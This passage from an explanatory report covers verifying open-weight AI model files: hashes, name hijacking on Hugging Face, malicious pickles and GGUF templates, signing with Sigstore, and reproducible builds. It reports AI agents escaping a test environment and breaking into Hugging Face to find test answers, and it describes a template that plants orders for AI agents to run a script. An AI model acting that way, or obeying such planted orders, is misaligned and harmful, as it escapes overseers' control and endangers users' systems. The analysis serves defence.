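American package-level tracing would also have exposed the resold bottle if somebody had asked for a trace. AmerisourceBergen's records would show that it sold that bottle to the first pharmacy and never to Gentek. But the routine paperwork covers only the latest sale, and Safe Chain could have copied genuine serial numbers from the bottles into its electronic records. The second pharmacist would need a reason for suspicion, such as a sticky label or a price below the manufacturer's own. Gilead's complaint describes Safe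 Chain's marketing partner as a link between distributors and independent pharmacies, so many of its customers were probably small enough for the exemption that runs to November 2027.

### Serial numbers and hashes

A serial number identifies a bottle and isn't tied to the pills inside, which is why a bottle with a valid number could contain Seroquel. A hash is computed from the contents and is the same for every exact copy, so a hash from a trusted source is far better than a serial number for detecting tampering. The route also matters less for a model. A copy of Heron that matches its hash can't have been corrupted on the way, whereas genuine Biktarvy may have been damaged by heat in transit.

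If two medicine bottles have the same serial number, at least one is probably fake, but model files with the same hash are normal because a popular open-weight model may have millions of identical copies. The European system of deactivating serial numbers therefore has no equivalent for model weights. If the first company to load Heron deactivated its hash, everyone else who had legitimately downloaded the model would be locked out.

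A developer that licenses a model privately could give each customer a slightly different set of weights, each with its own hash, and so work out which customer had leaked a copy. This is closer to putting a serial number on each pack of medicine. It is of little use for an open-weight model like Larch's, because Larch publishes the same files for everyone.

Unfamiliar hashes are a problem too. American law requires a manufacturer to treat a package as suspect when it receives a query about a number it never assigned. That rule is sensible for bottles, but applied to weights it would make every honest derivative suspect. Larch has never seen the hash of Tam's quantized copy or that of Deskside's fine-tuned version. A hub that quarantined every file unknown to the original developer would have to quarantine a large part of its catalogue.

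The Act's rules for repackagers are more helpful. A repackager puts its own identifier on each new package and must keep records for six years that link that identifier to the manufacturer's. Tam's attestation would link his files to Larch's in the same way, by listing the hashes of both. But repackaging leaves a tablet unchanged, so a laboratory can compare it with one of Gilead's. Tam's conversion changes the files, so a recipient would have to repeat it to check his record.

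### Authorised sources, quarantine and recall for weights

Larch could easily follow Gilead's example of listing its distributors by publishing the names of the accounts and mirrors it uses. Deskside should take the list from Larch's website and still check the hashes, because a listed distributor can be careless. The Texas wholesaler in Gilead's complaint had a proper licence and allegedly rented it out, and the operator of a listed mirror could be just as careless about whose files it hosts.

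Checking with the issuer is easier for weights than for medicines. Larch can publish one signed manifest, perhaps in a public log, and anyone can check a download against it without waiting for a reply. Larch can't vouch for Tam's copy this way, so Deskside has to check that copy with Tam. To check a claim about a transaction, someone still has to contact the issuer. If Deskside tells Corvane that it has a commercial licence from Larch, Corvane should ask Larch, using contact details it found itself. Safe Chain's lawyer vouched for a supplier based on a conversation that, according to Gilead, never took place.

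Quarantine would also work well for model weights. Suppose Deskside hears that an intruder controlled Tam's account during the week Deskside downloaded the model. It can search its servers for files with the suspect hash, stop serving them, and keep one copy for examination, as the drug rules require for an illegitimate product. This may be more disruptive than quarantining medicines. A pharmacy can put a few bottles on a separate shelf and stay open, but Deskside's banks would lose their chat service unless Deskside had kept an earlier model that it still trusted. Companies that run other people's weights would do well to keep such a model.

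Recalling an open-weight model is harder than recalling a drug. The Act requires a drug wholesaler to record which pharmacies it sold to, so each firm can pass a warning to the next. Larch has no such list for an open-weight model. A hub could contact account holders who downloaded the files, but not people who copied them from a mirror or a colleague's hard drive.

Larch could instead publish the hashes of the bad files, and the programs that load models could refuse any file whose hash is on the list. This would probably work well against exact copies held by people who want to comply.

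## Hijacked names, impostor models and the 2026 breach of Hugging Face

A list of bad hashes protects only people whose software checks hashes, and a program can fetch a model from Hugging Face by name alone. The name consists of the publisher's account and the model. If Deskside's engineers write "Larch/Heron" into their code, they get whatever files the hub holds under that name when the code runs. Attackers and security researchers have found several ways to put the wrong files there.

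### One missing letter

Two employees of the company Mithril Security, Huynh and Hardouin, gave an early demonstration in 2023. *PoisonGPT* describes how they edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave misinformation on one specific task and performed as before on others. When asked about the first Moon landing, the edited model credited the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded it to Hugging Face from an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a notice that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The notice didn't mention that the model would give false answers.

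Standard benchmarks did not reveal the edit, and a tester would have had to think to ask about the Moon. Comparing hashes with EleutherAI's files would have shown immediately that the files had been changed. But a recipient who had misread the account name would probably have looked for the hash on the same wrong page, where it would match the edited files.

### Names that a stranger can register

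An engineer who spells the publisher's name correctly can still download a stranger's files. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old account name. The new owner could then upload a model with the same name as the original, and every program that still requested that name would download the new model.

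How soon anyone notices depends on how the publisher left. If it deleted its account without moving its models, downloads fail, and somebody will probably look into it. If it first transferred its models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. Suppose Larch merges with another developer, moves Heron to the new firm's account and deletes its own. Tam's conversion script still requests "Larch/Heron" and keeps working for months. Then a stranger registers "Larch" and uploads a model named "Heron", which takes priority over the redirect, and Tam's script downloads the stranger's model without any error message.

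The problem also affects companies that copy models from the hub. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services on which customers can run models, both offered Hugging Face models whose publishers no longer existed. Google put a green check mark beside models it had verified would run on its service, and the mark stayed after the publisher had gone. Unit 42 registered an abandoned name from each catalogue, uploaded a model containing its own code, and gained access to the environment where the service ran the model. This was a container with limited scope on Google's service, while on Microsoft's the team got the permissions of the customer's endpoint, which it described as an initial access point into the customer's wider environment. The team removed the code afterwards. It also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects and in the catalogue of Kaggle,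 a Google-owned site for data scientists.

The check mark was tied to the model's name, not to the files Google had tested. If Google had recorded the hashes of those files and refused to deploy any others, it would have rejected the stranger's upload. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocking their deployment. The scans help, but an attacker can still take over a name between them, and they protect only Google's customers. Hugging Face could prevent most of these takeovers for all users by never letting anyone reuse the name of a deleted account.

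The same researchers reported in 2026 that an attacker could replace a model on its way into Vertex AI within about 2.5 seconds. Checking names doesn't help against this attack, because the customer has the right file and sends it to the right place. To detect the swap, the customer would need to hash the model before uploading it and compare the result with a hash of the model the service loaded.

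### Malicious code and altered weights

The danger in PoisonGPT came from its weights, but in most of the impostor models that researchers have caught since, it comes from a program that attacks the user's computer, regardless of the weights.

One impostor, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, briefly became the most popular model on Hugging Face. The security company HiddenLayer found it on 7 May 2026 and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The creator of the repository, or model folder, copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face took the repository down.

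By then it had reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two formulaic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. A place at the top of the list is therefore poor evidence of origin. Nobody outside the operation knows how many real people ran the script.

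Hashing the weights would not have caught the script, which was a separate file. A signed manifest would help only if the checking program also rejects files the manifest doesn't list, because an attacker can leave every genuine file untouched and add another.

Malicious code can also sit inside a weight file, depending on the format. For years, developers who built models with PyTorch, a popular toolkit, usually saved them in pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and those instructions can call functions. Developers use these calls to reconstruct complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to run a command on the computer of anyone who opens the file.

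Safetensors, the format that Hugging Face developed as a safer alternative, contains no instructions to run. The file begins with a table that gives each block of weights a name, a number type, a shape and a position. For example, an entry might describe a layer as an 8,192 by 8,192 grid of 16-bit numbers starting at a certain byte. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loading program copies into memory without running any code from the file. This is an improvement, and developers should use it. But Huynh and Hardouin could have saved PoisonGPT as safetensors, and it would have loaded safely and still produced the false claim that Gagarin landed on the Moon.

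Malicious models were on the hub well before 2026. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the security company ReversingLabs found models there that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the infected computer. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a more recent case. Another security company, JFrog, found a supposed version of the Llama 3.2 model, built by an AI agent, that contained no weights, only malicious pickles and Python scripts. Fourteen seconds after the upload on 24 November, the agent set off the malware on its own machine during a test, publishing its own passwords.

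PyTorch 2.6 and later versions would have blocked those pickles, because by default they load only weights and refuse other instructions. The Python scripts needed the user to switch on an option that lets a model run its own code, which users do because some legitimate models require it. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model that relied on scripts and had no weights or pickles to scan. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

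Two days later, a researcher publishing as malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan found five malicious models in GGUF, the format Tam uses. The models came from two accounts and had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

Besides weights, a GGUF file usually includes a chat template, a short script that arranges the user's messages into the form the model expects. In two of the five models, somebody had attached Windows malware after the weights, where the programs that run models never read, and had changed the template so that the model began every answer with a command. A user who pasted the command into Windows would unpack and start the malware. In the other three, when a message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake order telling any AI agent with command-line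 access to download and run a script. Loading the files did nothing by itself. Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the two files with attached malware.

The "What is" models have hidden behaviour and a trigger, so they fit the definition of a backdoor, but the backdoor is in the template rather than the weights. malspark's free tool can rebuild a clean file with identical weights. A laboratory that tested the extracted weights with its own template would therefore pass the model, but a customer who ran the original file would still be exposed. Corvane's testers should run the exact file that Deskside runs, including its template.

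The malspark scan inspected templates and the ends of files, which can't reveal edited weights. PoisonGPT would have passed, so the low rate of five in 3.27 million can't be used to estimate how many models like it are on the hub.

### The July 2026 breach

Those attackers all used Hugging Face as ordinary account holders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's own production systems, having escaped from their test environment. Both companies concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign began on 9 July and lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report states that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained administrator-level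 access to one cluster of servers.

The worry for anyone who had downloaded a model was that the agents might have changed its weights. Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and said the company's published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were "verified clean". "Verified" implies that someone compared the packages with a known good version. But "no evidence" may mean only that nobody had yet found a problem, and the company was still working out whether the agents had reached customers' data.

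Hugging Face was firmer eleven days later in its technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and that no other public models or datasets "were affected". The investigators based this on about 17,600 recovered actions. They had retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base, and matched these against Hugging Face's records.

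noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives more detail on the software. The agents had obtained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code. The company looked for unauthorised changes to the code and its build process and found none, and the published packages and images had the expected hashes. This matters for weights too. Many people download models with Hugging Face's own software, and a doctored version could announce a successful hash check for any file at all.

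Neither the report's summary nor noze's account of it describes a similar hash comparison for the weight files on the hub. The conclusion about models seems to rest on the logs, where the investigators found no action that changed a model.

That conclusion is probably right. Altering somebody's model would not have helped the agents pass their test. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the technical report, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*) that the agents sent destructive commands to the cloud service only in a mode that simulates the result. Still, the investigators could examine only what they recovered. Dubach calls such results "bounded findings" and notes, for example, that seeing no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not prove that nothing was taken.

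OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and had confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. An intruder with such credentials can replace a user's model through an ordinary upload, without breaching the hub's internal systems, and the hub would record the upload as the owner's work. To rule this out, somebody has to ask the account owners whether they recognise every change made in their names.

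METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied how the agents had behaved during the incident, mainly between 7 and 13 July, not whether the files on Hugging Face's servers are intact. Hugging Face brought in forensic specialists, but when the technical report appeared, noze listed independent forensic confirmation as still missing.

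### What would settle the matter

The most convincing evidence would be a hash from before 9 July, kept somewhere the agents could not reach. If Tam downloaded Heron in June and still has the files, he can hash them, download Heron again and compare the hashes. If they match, the hub's current files are the June files, and he doesn't need to rely on anyone's logs. Larch can do the same with its originals. Thousands of people hold old copies of a popular model, so a lasting change to the hub's version would be fairly easy to discover if some of them check. An obscure model with a dozen downloads may have no surviving copy outside the hub except its author's.

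The hash the hub displays beside a file is much weaker evidence after a breach, because an intruder who could replace the file may have replaced the hash too. A hash on Larch's own website is better, since an intruder would have to break into two companies to replace both the file and the hash. A signature from Larch is better still, because controlling both sites would not give the intruder Larch's private key.

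Even if June's hash matches today's, the files could have changed in between. Somebody could have swapped one on 12 July and restored the original on the 13th. If Deskside downloaded Heron that weekend, its engineers need to hash the copy they are running, because checking a fresh download wouldn't verify the files already on their servers.

Confirming that the whole hub is intact would take Hugging Face's help. The company could publish the hashes of every public weight file from a pre-breach backup that the agents could not have altered, along with the current hashes of the same files. Every difference should correspond to an upload that the model's owner recognises. An outside auditor could then hash a random sample of the stored files to check the published hashes. If one file in a thousand were wrong, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one bad file about 95 per cent of the time.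 A sample that size would almost certainly miss a single altered model among more than three million, so the owners of important models would still have to check their own.

Each day, Hugging Face could combine the hashes of all its public files into a single hash and publish it in a transparency log run by someone else. This would make the next breach easier to investigate, because if an intruder later changed a file and its displayed hash, the hub's files would no longer match the log.

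### Pinning a model to a commit

Unit 42's first recommendation for users is to pin each model to a commit. Hugging Face stores models with Git, which keeps every version of a set of files. Each saved version is called a commit, and its ID is a hash of its contents and the previous version's ID. For a very large file, the commit contains the file's SHA-256 hash instead of the file itself. A program that requests "Larch/Heron" at a particular commit ID is therefore requesting one exact set of files, whereas "Larch/Heron" alone usually means the latest version.

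Pinning a commit ID works well against hijacked names. A stranger who registers "Larch" can upload another Heron but cannot feasibly give it the old commit ID, so Tam's pinned script stops with an error instead of silently loading the substitute.

Pinning also protects users from a publisher who later turns malicious. The two GGUF models with attached Windows malware had harmless templates when they first appeared. On 26 November, the account's owner added a command to the templates that would start the malware. Someone who had pinned the earlier version would still have had the dormant malware, but not the command to start it.

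That user would still have had malware on the disk, because pinning preserves whatever version the user picked. Someone who pinned PoisonGPT to a commit would still be running PoisonGPT. The commit ID also has to come from a reliable source, because an engineer who copies it from an impostor's page will pin the impostor's model.

If Deskside's program sends the commit ID to the hub and accepts whatever comes back, an intruder who controls the hub can send different files. Deskside can guard against this by recording the SHA-256 hash of every file when its engineers test the model, keeping the list on its own systems, and having its software reject any file that doesn't match.

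Pinning stops fixes from arriving automatically. If Larch repairs a fault in Heron's template, Deskside will keep the fault until someone tests the new version and moves the pin. Pinning also doesn't help if the publisher deletes the model. For important systems, Unit 42 therefore recommends scanning and checking the model, then copying it to storage that the company controls. If Deskside had done that in June, its servers would not have needed to contact Hugging Face during the weekend of the breach.

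## Signing model files with the OpenSSF standard

The hash list on Deskside's own systems shows whether Heron has changed since Deskside's engineers tested it, but it can't show that Larch released those files, because Deskside made the list itself. Larch can supply that evidence by signing the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free signing tool on 4 April 2025 and published a common format for developers, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), as a specification in June. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explained in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that signing was needed because users of a hub had no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developer had intended during training.

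### From a folder of files to one signature

Suppose Larch has finished training Heron and has the weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template in a folder. An engineer runs one command. The tool hashes every file, and can split a very large file into sections so that several processors share the work. It then writes the hashes and file paths into the manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how the tool wraps the manifest in three layers. The innermost is a statement in the in-toto format, which software developers already use for claims about how files came to exist. The next layer is an envelope that holds the statement and Larch's signature. The outer layer, the bundle, adds what a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. Larch publishes all of this beside the model in one small file, usually named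 model.sig. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so the method works for safetensors, GGUF or any other format.

When Deskside verifies Heron, its copy of the tool checks the signature on the statement, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the signed list. Red Hat demonstrated this on a small IBM model. The demonstrator signed and verified the model, then deleted its settings file, and the next check failed although the weights had not changed. IBM also warns users of its Granite models to check that no files have been added, so an extra script added to Larch's folder should make the check fail too.

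The check covers only the files the signer included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through templates and other supporting files, which developers often leave unsigned or change after signing the weights. Signing the whole release, and checking all of it before running the model, would stop the attack. With OMS, Larch covers every file by pointing the tool at the whole folder.

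Hashing a big model takes time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to sign and verify at every stage of a model's life, and proposes using graphics chips. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured the added time for 140 gigabytes of data, the size of Heron. The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, but reading it all again afterwards to hash it added 53%, or about 20 minutes. Most of the delay therefore came from rereading the data from disk. The test machine's disk was fairly slow, so the hash calculation might account for more of the delay on faster equipment.

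### Three ways to hold a key

The kind of key Larch uses doesn't change the signature file's format, but it affects what recipients need to know and what a thief has to steal.

An ordinary key pair is the simplest option. Larch can generate it without any outside service, but has to get the public key to every recipient safely and protect the private key for years. Publishers often fail at this. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) studied Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures. In 2023, 97.1% of the files in their sample were signed, but only 72.9% of those signatures were valid. Over 99% of the failures came from problems with public keys, mostly keys that had expired, gone missing or become unusable.

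With a certificate, an authority vouches that a public key belongs to Larch. Recipients who trust the authority can accept the key without getting it from Larch separately. This method suits companies that already run an authority for their own staff, and it works on networks with no internet connection. A company can also write its own certificate, but a stranger has little more reason to trust that than a bare key. Larch must still protect a long-lived private key, which the tool lets it keep in a hardware device.

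The third method, and the tool's default, uses Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that also runs a free public signing service. The signer logs in instead of storing a private key. When Larch's engineer runs the command, a browser window opens and she logs in with the company's Google account (GitHub and Microsoft accounts also work). The tool creates a new key pair in memory. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that account. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The tool signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log called Rekor, and discards the private key. The log's timestamp shows that she signed while the certificate was valid, so recipients can still check the signature years later.

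With Sigstore, Larch has no long-lived key to lose, but recipients take on some of the difficulty. In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) analysed about 3,900 online discussions of problems with Sigstore and four similar systems. People complained especially often about command-line tools, the rules for whom to trust, and verification.

Larch publishes to strangers, so Sigstore is probably its best choice. A developer that supplies secret models to a few customers may prefer a certificate, because entries in the public log would reveal when it signed releases. It could also run a private copy of Sigstore.

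### How the log proves that an entry is there

Rekor's public log uses a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, to prevent its operator from secretly deleting an embarrassing entry.

In a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry, joins the eight hashes into four pairs and hashes each pair. It keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash, called the root, remains. If anyone alters an entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash computed from it, including the root.

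Suppose Heron's signature is entry 3. To prove that it is in the log, the log sends Deskside three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. Deskside's tool hashes Heron's entry, combines the result with the hash for entry 4, combines that result with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and then combines that with the hash for entries 5 to 8. If the final result matches the root that the log has signed, Heron's entry is in the log. Nobody can feasibly find three hashes that would lead from a missing entry to the same root.

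Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A log of eight entries needs three hashes because 2³ is 8, and a log of a billion needs 30 because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof for a billion entries is 30 × 32 = 960 bytes. Deskside can check that Heron is among them without downloading the other entries.

A hash tree also allows a consistency proof, which shows that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added at the end (Lib.rs, *CT Merkle*). *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) specifies both kinds of proof for the logs that record website certificates. Anyone who saved yesterday's root can request a consistency proof, and an operator that has since removed or changed an old entry cannot produce a valid one.

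A dishonest operator could still show Deskside one log and everybody else another, each internally consistent. To catch this, independent monitors compare the roots they have received, and a mismatch shows that the operator is keeping two versions.

### When someone steals a key or an account

If a thief copies an ordinary private key from a laptop at Larch, he can sign a poisoned version of Heron and send it only to Deskside, and Larch may never find out.

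If Larch uses Sigstore, the thief has to get into Larch's Google account instead. Fulcio will then issue him a genuine certificate, and his signature will pass verification. But Deskside's tool requires proof that the signature is in the log, so he has to leave a public entry under Larch's identity. Larch can watch for entries it didn't make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* points out that a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name also leaves an entry in the log.

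Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) recommends this kind of monitoring because other traces of a break-in are easier to hide and may go unnoticed for a long time. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the company's AICR team moved to a newer version of the log mainly so it could watch for signatures in its name that didn't come from a release.

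However, the log does not stop the attack. Deskside may install the poisoned model before Larch sees an alert, and if Larch isn't monitoring the log, there may be no alert. Sigstore's *Threat Model* says that detection depends on monitoring and recommends two-factor login for every signing account.

Recovery is harder with an ordinary key. Larch has to persuade every user to stop trusting the old key and to believe that the new one comes from Larch and not from the thief. Users also have reason to doubt Larch's older signatures, because the thief can backdate a forgery.

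Sigstore's certificates expire so quickly that there is little point in revoking them, but a forged signature made with one stays valid. No one can delete it from the log either, where entries are permanent "even if they're illegitimate", according to the abstract of a talk at KubeCon (2025). To warn recipients, Larch would have to publish the forged manifest's hash, and their software would have to check for it. If Larch knows that the thief had its account from 3 to 5 March, Deskside can use the log's timestamps to reject signatures from those days and keep trusting earlier ones.

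An intruder who took over Fulcio could issue certificates in anyone's name. These certificates would appear in the log, and Sigstore's administrators could replace Fulcio's keys using root keys that several holders keep offline. Until then, the false certificates would look valid to recipients.

### Knowing who should have signed

A valid Sigstore signature shows that someone with access to a particular account signed these files, but Deskside still has to know which account to expect. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool's documentation, explains that signing works with the default settings but verification has "no sensible defaults", so the user must supply the signer's identity and the login provider. For the Granite models, IBM tells users to expect the account Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login server. The provider matters because a badly run login service might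 let a stranger claim an IBM address.

If Deskside skips this step, the check is nearly worthless, because anyone can open a Google or GitHub account and get a valid signature. The creators of PoisonGPT could have signed it from an account named "EleuterAI", and a program that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted it. A post on the Sigstore blog describes this as a common failure. One of Sigstore's libraries has a setting that skips the identity check, named "WithoutIdentitiesUnsafe" to warn programmers.

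Deskside should get the expected identity from Larch's website or a contract, not from the page that offers the model. It should then save that identity and investigate any later release signed with a different one. This check would also expose a stranger who had re-registered Larch's old name on the hub, since the stranger couldn't log in to Larch's signing account.

A hub could do some of this work. On PyPI, Python's package registry, a project registers the build systems that may publish for it, and each signature must come from one of them. If Hugging Face kept similar records for models, download tools could look up the right signer without asking the user. But an intruder who controlled the hub could change those records, so companies with a lot at stake should keep their own.

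Checking that the right account signed a model doesn't stop an attacker from passing off last year's Heron as this year's, because both have valid signatures from that account. Kliukovkin proposes that recipients also specify the model's name and, where possible, its version. This works only if the signed statement includes those details, and the documentation for version 1.1.1 of the tool describes signed model descriptions as a future addition. For now, Deskside would be safer requiring the exact manifest hash of the release it wants.

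### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the largest adopter so far. Since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge, and the announcement's example is a listing of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signed the files, so a successful check shows that they are the ones NVIDIA published, but not that they match Meta's own release.

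To verify a model, NVIDIA's customers have to manually install the OpenSSF tool, download the model, signature and certificate separately, and run a command. Customers who follow the instructions download the certificate from the catalogue's own web address, so an intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace the certificate along with the model and signature. A customer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice that it had changed.

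Google has tried a more automatic method on Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a version in which the hub signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result. This would probably get far more models signed, because their authors would have nothing extra to do. But the signature would cover the model as uploaded, including any changes made after training. Anyone who took over Kaggle's login system could also sign as any user, though the log would record the forgeries.

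An impostor's account would also get a valid signature, in the impostor's name, so the case study is too optimistic in saying that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor. OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs with OMS but calls the work an experiment and the implementation a prototype.

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign individual commits, but few have done so. Schorlemmer and colleagues examined 2.02 million commits from 2023 and found signatures on about 1,240, only 296 of them valid. Hugging Face did not publish users' public keys, so outsiders couldn't work out why the others had failed. Each signature also covers only one commit, and the same model may contain unsigned ones.

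Those figures predate OMS. In June 2026 the hub began letting build systems publish models without a stored password, using an identity check like PyPI's. That could become a basis for signing, but Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists no model-signature feature among that month's changes. Publishers can add an OMS signature to a model's folder as an ordinary file. IBM does this for Granite, though it labels the feature experimental. IBM seems to be unusual among open-weight developers. In August 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* described signatures over a whole release as "rarely applied in open model hubs".

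Signature checking lags further behind. Sigstore concedes in its guide *The Importance of Verification* that if projects sign and nobody verifies, "we are no closer to our goal". In July 2026 Kliukovkin reported that enforcement when a serving system downloads a model "remains manual". KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models, would fetch Heron from a hub and start it without verifying a signature. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, and its developers were still reviewing the proposal. Sigstore offers an add-on that checks models on Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their servers, but somebody has to install it and specify which models to check.

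### The Coalition for Secure AI's three stages

CoSAI proposes that organisations adopt signing in stages. In the first stage, they treat a model as a sealed package. For example, Larch signs Heron's manifest and Deskside checks it. OMS already supports this stage.

At the second stage, each signature refers to the one before. Deskside would sign its fine-tuned model along with a reference to Tam's copy, and Tam's signature would refer to Larch's. Corvane could then follow the references back to Larch, but the references would not prove that Tam quantized the model honestly.

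At the third, the signed statements also include structured details, such as the training data and test scores, and software automatically applies a company's rules to them. Deskside might reject any model without a signed score on a refund test, though the score would be only as reliable as whoever signed it.

The later stages depend on everyone in the chain taking part. If Tam uploads his file without a signature, Deskside has no signature from him to refer to, however advanced its own system is. CoSAI therefore recommends fallback arrangements that preserve whatever partial checks are possible. Most chains will probably need them for some years.

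CoSAI also recommends signing a model both when training ends and at publication, so that changes an insider makes in between can be detected. Recipients should check a model when they download it and, ideally, again just before loading it, because another program on the same server could change the files after the first check. Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe only partly addresses this risk, since it checks the files at start-up but not again when only the main program restarts.

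### Objections to signing

A signature is no evidence of how a model behaves, and Larch's would be valid on the copper lantern version of Heron. But once somebody finds the backdoor, every company can use the signature to check whether it has the affected files, and Larch can't plausibly deny releasing them. CoSAI's paper is therefore wrong to suggest that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", since a signature on a backdoored model would be good evidence against its producer.

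An attacker can also delete Heron's model.sig file instead of forging a new one, because Heron runs just as well without it. CoSAI argues that nobody can pass off a model as a producer's if that producer signs everything, but this is true only for recipients who know about this practice and refuse unsigned files.

In the strict setting of Kliukovkin's KServe proposal, a model would not start if its signature were missing or invalid, or if the checking program had failed to examine it. A milder setting would only issue a warning, which Kliukovkin says must not be mistaken for a security control. Under the strict setting, an attacker who controls the storage could shut down Deskside's chat service by deleting one small file. Deskside can reduce that risk by keeping a verified copy of the model and its signature on its own systems.

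Deleting a signature also makes it easy to steal credit. The start-up that sells Heron as Kestrel can remove Larch's signature and add its own, which will be valid. If both signatures are in the log, the dates will show that Larch signed the same files first. But the start-up can prevent that comparison by changing the weights slightly, which changes their hash.

The most practical objection is that people won't bother to sign or check. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of files had signatures in 2023 at each of the three registries that didn't require them. News of major attacks and new security standards had no measurable effect on signing, so further appeals to publishers probably won't achieve much. Requiring signatures does get files signed, as at Maven Central, where 97.1% had signatures, but more than a quarter of those signatures were invalid. The researchers found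 no invalid signatures at Docker Hub, whose dedicated tool prevents publishers from uploading them, although only 1.0% of releases there were signed. Hugging Face could combine the two approaches by requiring signatures for new models and rejecting invalid signatures at upload. Download tools could then check signatures by default, which would add almost no time if they hash the files as they arrive.

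## Why a signature on the original does not cover the compressed copy

Even if every hub required signatures and every download tool checked them, Deskside couldn't use Larch's signature to verify the model it runs, because Larch didn't sign Tam's quantized copy. The most direct way to show that the copy is faithful is to quantize Heron again and check whether the two files are identical.

### Reproducible builds

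Ordinary software has the same problem. Programmers write source code, but users install the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it. If somebody tampered with the machine that did the compiling, the installed program can be malicious even if the source code is harmless.

OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code can recreate the finished files bit for bit. This usually requires knowing something about the original build environment. If several people independently compile the source and get the published hash, an attacker could have tampered with the build only by corrupting all their machines in the same way.

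Developers of Debian, a version of Linux, have worked on this for about a decade. They remove accidental differences, such as the build time or folder name, and record the rest in a small file that accompanies the package. The Reproducible Builds project tests Debian by building each package twice under deliberately different conditions. In the trixie release for standard PC processors, 36,427 packages (96.9%) came out identical.

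In May 2026 Debian's release team announced that its software was keeping new packages out of the next release if nobody could reproduce them (Gevers 2026, *bits from the release team*). *Re* (Gevers 2026), a follow-up message, allowed for exceptions and separated the stress test under varied conditions from an easier test, which rebuilds the packages Debian ships using their recorded build details. Gevers argued that the easier test is the one that matters to users. It would also be enough for Heron, since Deskside only needs somebody to be able to repeat what Tam did.

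### What goes into a quantized file

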